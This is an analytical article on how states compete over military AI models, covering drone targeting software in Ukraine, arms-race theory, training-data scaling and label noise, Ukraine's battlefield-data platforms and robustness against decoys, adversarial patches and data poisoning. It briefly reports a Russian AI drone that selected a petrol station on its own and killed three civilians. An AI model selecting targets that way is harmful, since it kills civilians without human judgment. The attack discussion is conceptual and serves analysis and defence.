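# Arms races in algorithmic capability: how states compete over the data, robustness and weights of military AI models

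## What states compete over, and what counts as an arms race

Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in drone video, steer weapons that have lost their radio link and sort intercepted messages. States that do so compete over how well this software works as well as how many ships, aircraft or drones they own. Suppose two armies have the same number of drones with identical hardware, but only the first army's software can detect a truck parked under a net. The first army will destroy more trucks, but an observer who only counts drones will rate the two armies as equals.

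The closest measured case comes from the war in Ukraine, though it does not match that one exactly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. By its account, small drones that a pilot steers by video hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time, and 70 to 80 percent of the time when software flies the final approach. An army using the software therefore needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, instead of five to ten. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module that does this, costs $50 to $100 and fits an ordinary drone frame. Its founder told The Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent, though these numbers were preliminary and came from the seller.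 All of these figures compare software with a human pilot, whose signal the enemy is often jamming, and a highly skilled pilot already hits 30 to 50 percent of the time. The figures show that software can make the same airframe much more effective, but not how much a better model would improve on a good one.

### How a model is made and used

Here, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Ukraine's Avengers team, a group of volunteers who later joined the Ministry of Defence's work on its Delta battlefield map, has gone through every stage of making one since 2022. CSIS describes the work in some detail.

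The team first collected footage from fixed cameras along major roads. People then labelled this data by marking each vehicle in the picture and recording what it was. The ministry had too few staff for this, so volunteers and private companies did much of the labelling, and the team wrote common rules (on resolution, season and so on) so that everyone's labels would match.

Next, a training program feeds the model an image, compares the model's output with the label, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its next output closer to the label. It repeats this over a great many images. The adjusted numbers, called weights, hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

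The Avengers team tests its models on images that are not in the training data, because a model can score well on pictures it has effectively memorised. For a given Russian tank, the test images include other paint colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone netting.

A tested model still has to be built into a weapon or an information system. Grossman and Goldman (2026) explain in *From Data to Victory* that the model usually produces a score, and the surrounding system acts when the score crosses a threshold. To lock a drone on to a target, the pilot marks a patch of the image, the model scores patches in each later frame by how likely they are to show the same object, and the drone steers towards the most likely one. When a system uses a threshold to raise an alarm, choosing the threshold is also a military decision, because a lower one detects more tanks but mistakes more tractors for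 tanks.

Developers have to collect data and train a model again when conditions change. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound, needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type of drone to train on. Its operators then update the software of every station remotely.

The Avengers team faced a harsher version of this problem early on. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine in 2022, their vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads, and the models trained on road cameras became much less useful. Drone video showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes and resolutions. Such a gap between the conditions in the training data and those in use is called distribution shift. For example, a hypothetical model might recognise 90 percent of vehicles in the open and 40 percent of those under nets. If one vehicle in ten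 is under a net, the model finds 85 percent of all vehicles. If the enemy buys more nets and the share rises to six in ten, the model finds only 60 percent, even though its weights have not changed.

Robustness is the extent to which a model's performance holds up through such changes, including those an enemy causes on purpose. A military's algorithmic capability is how well its models do their tasks under the conditions in which forces use them. Because performance may not hold up when conditions change, a months-old test score is little evidence of that capability by itself. A state can compete by improving its own models or by attacking its rival's. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, lists data theft, data corruption and model manipulation among the new lines of attack.

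### How a model differs from a ship

Warships are a useful comparison because much of the thinking about arms races began with them. Seven of the thirteen races in the best-known list of past arms races, which the political scientist Samuel Huntington drew up in *Arms Races* (1958), were naval.

A second copy of a model costs almost nothing because the model is a file, whereas the second battleship of a class costs nearly as much as the first. The model's owner pays for data, labelling and training once and can then put the model on ten thousand drones, though each drone still needs its own small computer. Theft is serious for the same reason, since a rival that steals the file can also copy it at almost no cost. Until the weights leak, however, a model is harder for a rival to copy than the drone that carries it. According to CSIS, an adversary can reproduce drone hardware within weeks,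 but encrypting the software on board slows copying considerably.

An outside observer cannot count or inspect models as an attaché once counted hulls in a dockyard, since two drones with different weights look the same in a photograph. The substitutes are poor. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reviews deployed systems, research spending, manufacturing and business adoption, and finds so little agreement on which of them matter that a careful selection can support any story. States have misjudged each other's strength even when comparing numbers of soldiers, which both sides agree how to count. Huntington notes that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

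Models also lose value as conditions change. Huntington points out that in the age of sail, a navy could build a ship in a few months and use it for most of a century. Industrial warships became outdated much faster, mainly because navies kept launching better ones. A recognition model can fail even when the enemy has nothing better, for example because the enemy has repainted its trucks. Ukrainian engineers therefore retrain their models often, and a lead in models depends more on how fast a military can collect and label data, train a model and send out the update than on what it has at a given moment.

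The last difference is who builds the models. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) puts two private companies at the centre of its account of AI on the Ukrainian front, Palantir and Perennial Autonomy, the latter founded by the former Google head Eric Schmidt. Zvook's sound recognition came out of work with Respeecher, a startup that had made artificial voices for Hollywood. The American drone maker Skydio first wrote its tracking software to follow athletes. Private yards also built warships before 1914, but they sold guns and armour to navies, whereas much of the skill behind military models comes from firms with mostly civilian customers, and the money they spend on it appears in no defence budget. National programmes also overlap. *Ukraine and NATO have developed AI models for predicting UAV attacks*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that British defence companies will be able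 to train their own models on Ukrainian battlefield data.

### Early claims of a race

The phrase "AI arms race" is older than most of these systems. In 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable. In 2018, Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said there might be such a race but the United States was not yet in it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security recounts both statements in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

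Robert Work, who helped set up the Pentagon's algorithmic warfare effort as deputy secretary of defense, told Axios in November 2021 that "the side with the best algorithms is going to have a decisive advantage" (*An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"*). He thought China was already ahead in several areas, including access to data. Earlier, after leaving office, he had told an audience that he could not shake the feeling of losing ground to competitors, according to FedScoop. *US at risk of losing AI arms race to China and Russia*, in The Week, reported that he called the moment another Sputnik.

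This was a forecast, and Work was by then on the advisory board of an AI company's government arm. His evidence was a Pentagon war game in which less experienced officers with AI assistance beat veterans without it. If that result holds up, it is a reason to have AI, but it doesn't show whether the best algorithm beats the second best.

### Huntington's definition

Whether any of this amounts to an arms race depends on what the term means. Huntington defines an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalition of states" that results from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. To be "competitive", each side must set the quantity or quality of its arms with an eye to the other's. A state is not in a race if it arms to help its industry, to reduce unemployment, or because it thinks it needs a certain force whatever its neighbours do. Huntington's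 example is the United States Navy, which grew in the 1880s and 1890s for reasons apparently unrelated to any other power. He also rejected the idea of a general arms race among many states, which he took to be either no race at all or a set of two-sided races. By his definition, the "global" race of the 2015 letter would count only if it consisted of two-sided races.

Huntington distinguished two kinds of arms race. In a quantitative race, states add more of the forces they already have, as France and Germany did with their armies between 1871 and 1914. In a qualitative race, they replace existing weapons with more effective ones, as France did in the 1850s when it built steam warships to compete with a British fleet that was far superior in sailing ships. Most races combine the two. Competition over models is mainly qualitative, since new weights replace old ones on the same airframe. Huntington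 thought qualitative races were less likely to end in war.

He also distinguishes races between similar forces, such as battleships against battleships, from races between complementary ones, such as bombers against air defences. Counting is usually enough to compare similar forces, but comparing complementary ones requires judging how well one kind of weapon works against another. A recognition model facing decoys and jammers belongs to the complementary kind.

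### How well the present competition fits

Russia and Ukraine constantly adapt to each other. Russian jamming cut the link between pilots and drones, and Ukraine responded with models that lock on to the target before the drone reaches the jammer, as Grossman and Goldman recount. Both sides have been building machine learning into new drones, though the Institute for the Study of War, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, described the adaptations of mid-2025 as limited. Ukraine's use of AI has clearly grown. In 2024, according to CSIS, it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and built nearly two million drones of all kinds. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites an analyst at the defence publisher Janes as saying that by May 2026 Ukraine could launch hundreds of its Hornet drones at a rough target area over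 100 miles away and leave the software to find the vehicles. The increases are reciprocal and the two states have conflicting purposes, but Huntington's definition, read literally, covers only peacetime, so this is wartime adaptation rather than an arms race.

The United States and China are at peace, and the fear on the American side is well documented. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race in which speed wins, and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, cited China's plans and resources in a report that called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. The proposal is close to Huntington's idea of an armaments goal set by reference to a rival, although it was a recommendation and not a budget. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley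 sold Washington an AI race* stresses that Schmidt chaired the commission and that industry insiders filled it. If their interests drove the proposal, part of the increase fits Huntington's category of arming to aid industry.

There is less evidence about China's side, and much of it concerns AI in general. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the objection that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost all those promoting the stronger versions of the race narrative are Western. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, however, finds that policymakers in both countries increasingly describe AI as an area of strategic rivalry tied to military superiority. Both could be right, since a government can see a rivalry without matching the other side's programmes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*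 (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race narrative becomes widely accepted.

Scharre rejects the label on other grounds. He uses a definition that requires abnormally fast growth in military spending, and he finds military AI spending far too small to qualify. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and described the contest with China as one of adoption. His figures are reasonable evidence against a spending race like the one over dreadnoughts. They are weaker evidence on whether states compete over models, because copying a model costs almost nothing and private firms bear much of the expense, so a state could improve its models quickly with little effect on its defence budget. This undercuts his argument against the label but does not show that the label is right.

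It is still unclear whether the two sides are responding to each other or modernising in parallel, which *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats as one of the factors that decide whether a build-up leads to war. This is an old question in strategic studies. An essay reprinted in *From the Archive 1.1* (2021) observes that states which think they may fight each other will naturally attend to the military balance, so ordinary prudence and an arms race can look much the same, and that scholars had yet to agree on which cases count. Huntington called an arms race a matter of degree. On his terms, the United States behaves, at least in its public statements, like one party to a qualitative race with China. Showing that China is the other party would require evidence that it made decisions about military models in response to particular American decisions. General statements of rivalry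 from Beijing are not enough.

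## How training data becomes military performance

More training data usually makes a model better, but each further improvement takes more data than the last. Researchers who train models on datasets of different sizes often find that the error follows a curve of this kind:

error(n) = E + A·n^(-b)

Here n is the number of training examples. E is the error that remains however much data the developer adds, for example because some frames are too blurred for anyone to tell what they show. The other term, A·n^(-b), is the reducible error, where A sets its scale and b sets how quickly it shrinks as n grows.

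With b = 0.35, training on ten times as many examples multiplies the reducible error by 10^(-0.35), or about 0.45. Suppose a model that finds vehicles has an irreducible error E of 5 percent and, after training on 50,000 labelled frames, a reducible error of 20 percent, so it gets 25 percent of cases wrong. It would get about 14 percent wrong with 500,000 frames, about 9 percent with 5 million, and about 7 percent with 50 million. A state with ten times its rival's data would therefore lead in accuracy by about 11 percentage points if the rival had 50,000 frames, but by only about 2 if the rival had 5 million.

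The value of b depends on the task. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) fitted curves of this type to two language tasks and found that b was about 0.25 for translation and 0.40 for predicting text. At those values, ten times the data cuts the reducible error by 44 percent for translation and 60 percent for predicting text. The value for a model that recognises vehicles in drone video could fall outside this range.

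### Wrong labels

The curve does not account for labelling mistakes, which make some examples worse than others. Suppose labellers have to say whether an object is a military vehicle, and give the wrong answer at random in a share q of cases. Reaching the same accuracy then takes about 1/(1-2q)^2 times as much data.

If the error rate q is 20 percent, labellers mark 80 of every 100 tank frames correctly and 20 wrongly. The 20 wrong labels cancel out 20 right ones, leaving a net 60, so the signal is 0.6 times as strong as it would be with clean labels. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so the developer needs 1/0.6^2, or about 2.8 times, as many frames for the signal to stand out equally clearly. Five million frames with 20 percent of labels flipped are therefore about as useful as 1.8 million clean ones.

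| Share of labels flipped | Data needed, compared with clean labels | What 5 million frames are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times | 5 million |
| 5% | 1.2 times | 4.1 million |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 3.2 million |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1.8 million |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 0.8 million |
| 40% | 25 times | 0.2 million |

Developers can reduce these errors by asking several people to label the same frame and taking the majority answer. If three people each err independently in 20 percent of cases, the majority is wrong in about 10 percent, and 5 million frames are worth about 3.1 million clean ones. But this takes 15 million labels, which would be worth 5.4 million clean frames if each were used on a different frame. An army with more footage than its labellers can get through, as Ukraine had, therefore gains more by labelling new frames. The exception is a rare target for which it has only a few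 thousand frames. Once those are all labelled, it gains more by checking them again.

All of this assumes the mistakes are random. If labellers consistently mark fuel trucks under nets as civilian lorries, the model learns to do the same, and more data with the same mistake will not correct it. When an enemy plants such examples, it is called data poisoning.

Subramanyam and his co-authors also measured the effect of damaged training examples. They added a quality score Q, the share of examples left intact, so that the error due to limited data becomes B/(D^β·Q^γ), where D is the amount of data and β corresponds to b. For each task, they trained small language models on three dataset sizes at seven quality levels, from Q = 1 down to Q = 0.5, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 63 runs. To damage an example, they blanked out half of its words or word fragments in the translation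 task and replaced half of them with random ones in the text-prediction task. The fitted γ was about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for text prediction.

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models tolerate moderate corruption better than theory predicts, but they compare exponents that measure different things. The theoretical exponents, about 1 for noisy measurements and 2 for flipped labels, describe how the effective amount of data shrinks, while the fitted exponents (γ) describe how the error grows. Dividing γ by β makes the two comparable and gives about 0.7 for translation and 1.0 for text prediction. In text prediction, then, damaging half of the examples did about as much harm as deleting them, which is roughly what the simpler theory predicts.

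By these estimates, a dataset with a fifth of its examples damaged is worth 80 to 86 percent of a clean one, compared with 36 percent when a fifth of the labels are flipped. The gap makes sense because a half-scrambled sentence still contains usable words, whereas a flipped label gives the model a wrong answer. Blurred or partly blocked drone footage is probably more like the scrambled text, but the experiments used text and artificial damage, so they are only a rough guide to images.

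### Coverage

A large and accurately labelled dataset can still leave out the conditions that matter. Suppose an army has 4.95 million frames of vehicles in daylight and 50,000 at night, and that the model learns nothing about night from daylight frames. With the numbers used above, the reducible error is about 4 percent by day and 20 percent by night. If half of all targets appear at night, the average is 12 percent. Adding 5 million daylight frames lowers the average to 11.6 percent, while adding 450,000 night frames lowers it to 6.5 percent with less than a tenth of the labelling. In practice, a model carries some of what it learns from day to night, so the real difference would be smaller, but the army would still gain more by filming at night.

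Counting frames overstates how much useful training data a video archive contains. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a model learns little more from a minute of film of one parked tank than from a few stills. At 25 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would amount to only 56 hours of video. The variety of vehicles, places and seasons shown matters more than the number of frames.

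### Why national totals mislead

Much of the public debate has been about how much data each country has. *AI Superpowers* author Kai-Fu Lee wrote that "data is the new oil, China is the new Saudi Arabia". Robert Work also listed access to data among the areas where China leads. On this view, China should build better military models because it has 1.4 billion people, extensive surveillance and access to data that private companies hold.

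In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued that because a military model performs one particular task, a state needs suitable data for that task. Suitable data is stored digitally, cleaned, labelled and formatted for a training program. CSET calls this stage the experimentation phase, and argues that the first country to reach it for a given application has an advantage there. A country could therefore be ahead in recognising ships but behind in recognising artillery.

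CSET also argued that China's commercial data was unlikely to give it an advantage in military operations. Military data is specific to its environment, and CSET saw little ability to transfer commercial data, or models trained on it, to military uses. For example, millions of hours of city traffic contain few vehicles that are trying to hide and no roads full of shell craters. CSET added that newer techniques might make large real-world datasets less important, but that the military usefulness of those techniques was still unclear.

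### Ukraine's data platforms

In CSET's terms, Ukraine has reached the experimentation phase for models that recognise vehicles, soldiers and drones. The Ministry of Defence team behind DELTA has built Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train their own models on battlefield data. The dataset contains 5 million annotated frames, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, reconnaissance drones and Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia uses against Ukraine. Most come from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding new ones.

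Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), which relays an article in The New York Times, counts 5 million videos rather than frames. The ministry's figure is the better one to use, and the difference is large, since even a short video has hundreds of frames. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said the frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights. If that also holds for today's 5 million frames, the average is between 50 and 500 per flight. The dataset would then be much more varied than 56 hours of continuous film, though these figures do not show how the flights divide between seasons, hours of the day and sectors of the front.

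The ministry claims that a detection system trained on this dataset processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, points out that nobody outside the system has audited these figures. The 70 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because calculating it requires knowing how many targets the system missed, and the ministry doesn't explain how it counts those. It also gives no false alarm rate, and a system can detect more targets simply by raising more alarms. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's earlier *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* has the same weakness, since a count of detections doesn't show how many targets the system missed or how many detections were wrong.

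One company that trained a model on the platform reported a false-signal rate below 5 percent during training, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*. This could mean that fewer than 5 percent of the model's alarms are false, which would make it very precise. It could also mean that the model wrongly flags up to 5 percent of harmless objects, in which case the share of correct alarms depends on how rare targets are. For example, among 1,000 objects of which 10 are military, a model that finds 7 of the 10 could also raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

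Ukraine runs a second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, within its defence innovation cluster Brave1. Several Ukrainian ministries and military bodies set it up with Palantir, the American data company. It includes ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. These are mainly meant to help companies build interceptor drones that find Shaheds on their own. The Ukrainian defence ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* claims that such data significantly improves recognition accuracy, but gives no before-and-after figures.

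Fewer companies use Avengers Labs. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reports, citing the ministry, that more than 30 Ukrainian firms were training models there by September 2026 and that three of the resulting products were in use at the front. The number of products is probably the better indicator, because a firm counts as a user even if its model never works.

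### The opening to allies

Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Fedorov announced on 12 March 2026 that Ukraine would offer this data to its allies, after foreign governments and companies had asked for access. A cabinet resolution that month bars applicants that have owners or managers with ties to Russia, have businesses there or are under sanctions. In April Ukraine announced a partnership with Germany that covers data from DELTA and other military systems.

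Britain was the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers Labs itself. President Volodymyr Zelensky and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed the agreement in Kyiv on 24 August. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* commits both sides to begin with pilot projects and to respect each other's sovereignty over data, but states that it creates no legally binding obligations. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was considering using the data to identify targets and support decisions.

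The first pilots range more widely. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) names three British companies, the fibre-optic sensor maker Sintela, the AI firm Mind Foundry and the simulation software maker Skyral. According to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, one project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that guards British bases, and another concerns low-power chips for drones.

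A month later the British defence ministry invited up to twelve companies to propose uses for the platform, especially for drones that have lost their radio link or satellite navigation. The companies get access only after Ukraine completes its export-control checks. Denmark followed on 17 November. Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026) reports that Danish forces will train their own models on the platform and develop new ones jointly with Ukraine.

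Ukraine charges no money for the data. According to Slovo i Dilo, companies must instead license any software they develop with it to Ukraine's armed forces, so Ukraine receives some of the models that its data makes possible. Britain also offers access to its universities, researchers and technology firms. According to DroneXL, Britain's side of the exchange also includes permission for the missile maker MBDA to release classified information so that Ukraine can assemble SCALP cruise missiles. The British announcement mentions the missile decision alongside the data agreement but doesn't describe it as given in return for the data.

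### Training on data without taking it away

Ukraine lets partners train models on the dataset without handing it over. A company chooses the kind of footage it needs, such as tanks in winter, trucks at night or Russian drones seen by a thermal camera. It then trains its model in an isolated environment on an encrypted platform, which runs on cloud servers outside Ukraine. The company cannot watch the videos or download the dataset. After training, it can install the model on an aerial drone, a ground robot or a naval drone.

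Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry also removes identifying information and delays the release of footage so that it does not endanger troops. She adds that Ukraine had already shared combat data with allies for AI training, but letting a foreign country use its model-training platform was new.

This protects Ukraine's position better than handing over the files would. A partner with a copy could train new models on it indefinitely. Under the current terms, it leaves with weights suited to footage from a particular period and has to come back when Russian equipment or camouflage changes. But developers who cannot look at the images will struggle to find out why their model fails. If a model keeps missing howitzers, the cause could be wrong labels, too few examples or a badly designed model, and a developer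 would normally check the frames first. British and Danish companies therefore depend on the quality of Ukraine's labels, and Ukraine has not published the labels' error rate.

### Pretrained models and synthetic data

The demand for Ukraine's data supports CSET's main argument. Britain describes its AI industry as the third largest in the world, yet its companies still wanted this footage. According to Slovo i Dilo, the New York Times found that Western arms companies are short of real combat data. This suggests that buyers expect the data to help. Measuring how much it helps would require training the same model with and without it and testing both versions on new combat footage.

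CSET's claim about commercial models has held up less well. Developers of recognition models now almost always start with a model pretrained on a large general collection of images and continue its training on a smaller set of their own. The model learns from the general images to pick out edges, wheels and shadows, which tanks share with tractors. On the curve at the start of this section, the developer therefore begins with a lower reducible error and needs fewer military frames to reach a given accuracy. The Dataroom lets companies fine-tune existing models in this way as well as train new ones.

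Civilian software, such as Skydio's tracking and Zvook's sound recognition, has also reached the battlefield more directly. A drone can follow a target that the pilot has marked without being able to recognize a Russian howitzer, so commercial experience transfers well to tracking but less well to telling one camouflaged vehicle from another. This transfer helps both China, which has a large civilian AI industry, and the United States.

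Data from one war may transfer imperfectly to another, just as commercial data may transfer imperfectly to combat. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told The New York Times that Ukrainian footage may be less effective in conflicts with different weapons and equipment. The Russian vehicles in the dataset suit Denmark and Britain, which are preparing mainly for a possible war with Russia, but a state that expects to fight over islands in the Pacific would gain much less from the data.

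Synthetic data might fill some of the gaps. A simulator can draw a tank under a net, in snow, at dusk and from any angle, and the label is always right because the program placed the tank there. Developers can produce a million frames of a situation that cameras have rarely filmed. But simulated snow and heat differ from real snow and heat, and a model may learn to rely on details found only in the simulation. This is another case of distribution shift, and developers need real footage to measure it. Britain and Ukraine's declaration lists synthetic data as a subject for academic research, which suggests that they do not yet regard it as a replacement for combat footage. Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation.

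Grossman and Goldman argue that the advantage comes from the whole process of collecting and processing data, building models and deploying them, while degrading the enemy's ability to do the same. The Ukrainian case fits this view better than it fits the comparison of data to oil. Cameras on both sides of the front produce enormous amounts of footage, but Ukraine's bargaining power comes from having turned part of it into labelled frames on a working platform.

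### What Russia, China and the United States can draw on

Russia is fighting the same war, so it should have plenty of raw footage. Its drones have filmed Ukrainian troops using Western tanks and armoured vehicles, and that footage would also be useful in a war against NATO. It is much less clear how much of it Russia has labelled and pooled, and by CSET's argument the footage's value depends on that. Russia does field drones with recognition software. DroneXL reports that in July 2026 a Russian AI drone selected a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on its own and killed three civilians. A single strike is weak evidence about the model's training data.

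China has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, long before small drones carried video cameras. The PLA therefore has no modern combat footage of its own comparable to Ukraine's and must rely on exercises, simulation and material from other countries' wars. Film of exercises can be labelled almost perfectly because the organisers know where every vehicle is. But the vehicles are mostly Chinese, and soldiers playing the enemy have less reason to hide well than soldiers under fire. The shortage is probably less serious at sea, because Chinese satellites and aircraft can photograph foreign warships in open water in peacetime, just as American ones can photograph China's.

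The United States has drone video from two decades of war in Iraq and Afghanistan, and in 2017 the Pentagon began labelling such footage for machine learning under a programme called Project Maven. Much of it shows small groups of fighters and ordinary cars, filmed where the enemy had little ability to jam drones. American agencies can pay for large-scale labelling by contractors such as Enabled Intelligence in Virginia, but labelling cannot make up for footage that was never recorded. In late August 2026 the United States still had no agreement on Ukrainian data, according to DroneXL. Its July statement of intent with Ukraine covered testing and eventually producing Ukrainian drones. Palantir's part in the Dataroom gives an American company experience with such data but does not give the Pentagon the right to use it.

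### How fast battlefield data ages

The value of these archives depends on how long footage remains useful, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of this. The closest figure is for drone designs, which cUAS Hub says "reportedly evolve every six weeks" on Ukraine's battlefields. Footage may age at a different rate. The hull of a Russian tank looks much as it did in 2022, while the nets and cages that crews put over it have changed repeatedly.

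The value of a military's training data depends heavily on how quickly the data goes out of date. Suppose, hypothetically, that an army labels 100,000 new frames a week and each frame loses half its value every six weeks. The archive will never be worth more than about 900,000 fresh frames, because at that point old frames lose value as fast as new ones add it. If the fighting stops and no new footage arrives, less than 1 percent of that value is left after a year. If a frame instead takes two years to lose half its value, the archive can grow to the equivalent of about 15 million fresh frames and keeps 71 percent of its value after a year without new footage.

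If battlefield footage loses its training value quickly, only a state at war, or one with continuing access to data from another state's war, can have good data, and the advantage disappears soon after a ceasefire. If footage loses value slowly, Ukraine's archive would remain valuable for years, and a rival that stole a copy would gain a great deal. The rate also determines how much value Ukraine's partners lose when footage is released late. A six-week delay would halve a frame's value in the fast case and reduce it by about 4 percent in the slow one. Ukraine could measure the rate by training a model on footage up to a given month and testing it on footage from each later month.

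## How models hold up against deception and tampering

A model that found most enemy vehicles in June may miss many of them in December. Snow may have changed the background, or the enemy may have brought in a vehicle that is missing from the training data. This is natural distribution shift, because nobody made these changes to defeat the model. The enemy may instead have put out decoys, repainted its vehicles or changed how they appear to radar and heat sensors, which is deception in use. Or someone may have tampered with the model before the army used it, by planting false examples in its training data or altering its weights.

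An army that misdiagnoses why its model fails will choose the wrong remedy. If snow is the problem, it needs footage of vehicles in snow. If the enemy is using deception, it can train the model on disguised vehicles or compare the camera's picture with that of a second sensor. If someone has tampered with the model, more footage may not help, and the army needs to control who can change the data and the weights.

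Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that as military AI systems become more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to distinguish from ordinary failure. If a fielded model starts missing vehicles, one possible check is to run its weights again on the images the army used to test them before release. If the score has fallen, something has changed the weights or the software around them. If it has not, the cause probably lies in the new images, and people have to look at the missed vehicles to find out whether snow or netting hid them. This check cannot detect poisoning that happened before the original test, because the model will score the same as it did then.

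Armies can prepare for much natural shift because winter and fog return every year. Three researchers from the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2022, advised collecting images of each vehicle in varying light, from different angles, partly hidden, and in infrared as well as daylight. New equipment and changes in how the enemy moves are harder to prepare for. The Russian withdrawal, for example, made the Avengers team's road-camera models less useful.

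Developers need to test models separately against natural changes in the data and deliberate attacks, because a model can cope with one and fail under the other. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents a tool that runs the same detector on clean images, on images with ordinary flaws such as noise and blur, and on images that attack software has altered. The images are everyday photographs, so the scores are only weak evidence of how a detector would perform in combat.

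### Why deception is harder to withstand than bad weather

Suppose a model misses trucks in 2 percent of all combinations of light, angle and background. A truck will end up in one of those combinations by chance about 2 percent of the time, but an enemy that knows them can try to put every truck in one. The model's average score therefore predicts its performance well in changing weather but poorly against an enemy.

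An enemy can deceive a targeting model by very simple methods. The Army Cyber Institute researchers note that if a model has learned to recognise tanks in desert camouflage, the enemy can repaint its tanks in woodland colours so that the model misses them. Decoys make the model report vehicles that are not there. If an army has 100 guns and 200 decoys that a model cannot tell from guns, two out of three shells fired at the model's detections will be wasted.

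Researchers have also developed printed patterns that exploit a particular model's weaknesses. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patterns on a model that detects cars from above. The patterns lowered the model's confidence both on screen and outdoors, but a different arrangement worked best in each setting. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the model, including its weights, which an enemy rarely does.

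Another drawback of such patterns, according to *VFACamou* (2026), is that people can easily see them, so a soldier who hides from the software may stand out to a human observer. The paper proposes patterns that blend into the surroundings. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns that look more like ordinary camouflage and could help defence organisations test their own detectors, but it explicitly does not claim that they would hide anyone in the field. For now, the paint, nets and decoys that armies already own are probably the more serious threat to recognition models.

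### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to attack the model during training, so that it learns from its worst mistakes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the aim of this adversarial training as a single formula:

min_θ E_(x,y)~D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. The disturbance δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of all changes the developer assumes an enemy could make. D is the range of images the model will process, and E is the average over them (not the irreducible error of the previous section).

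For a picture of a tank, S might contain every change that alters each colour value by at most 2 percent. The inner part of the formula, max, is a search for the change in S that makes the model's output most wrong. The outer part, min, is a search for weights that keep this worst-case loss, averaged over all images, as low as possible. Ordinary training leaves out the inner search and minimises the loss on the unaltered pictures.

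Adversarial training takes much more computing than ordinary training because of its inner search for changes to each image that fool the model. Developers usually carry out this search in small steps, each of which takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With ten search steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. Mądry and colleagues also found that a model needs to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

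The model usually needs more data too, because it has to classify every permitted variation of a picture correctly, as well as the picture itself. This makes the boundary between tanks and tractors more complicated, so the model needs more examples to learn it. Even then the results can be modest. Mądry and colleagues' best models correctly classified more than 89 percent of handwritten digits under the team's strongest attacks, but only 46 percent of small colour photographs.

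If the loss is low for every disturbance in S, no disturbance in S will fool the model, but this guarantee does not cover disturbances outside S. For example, training a model against faint changes in colour does not teach it to recognise the truck when a net hides half of it.

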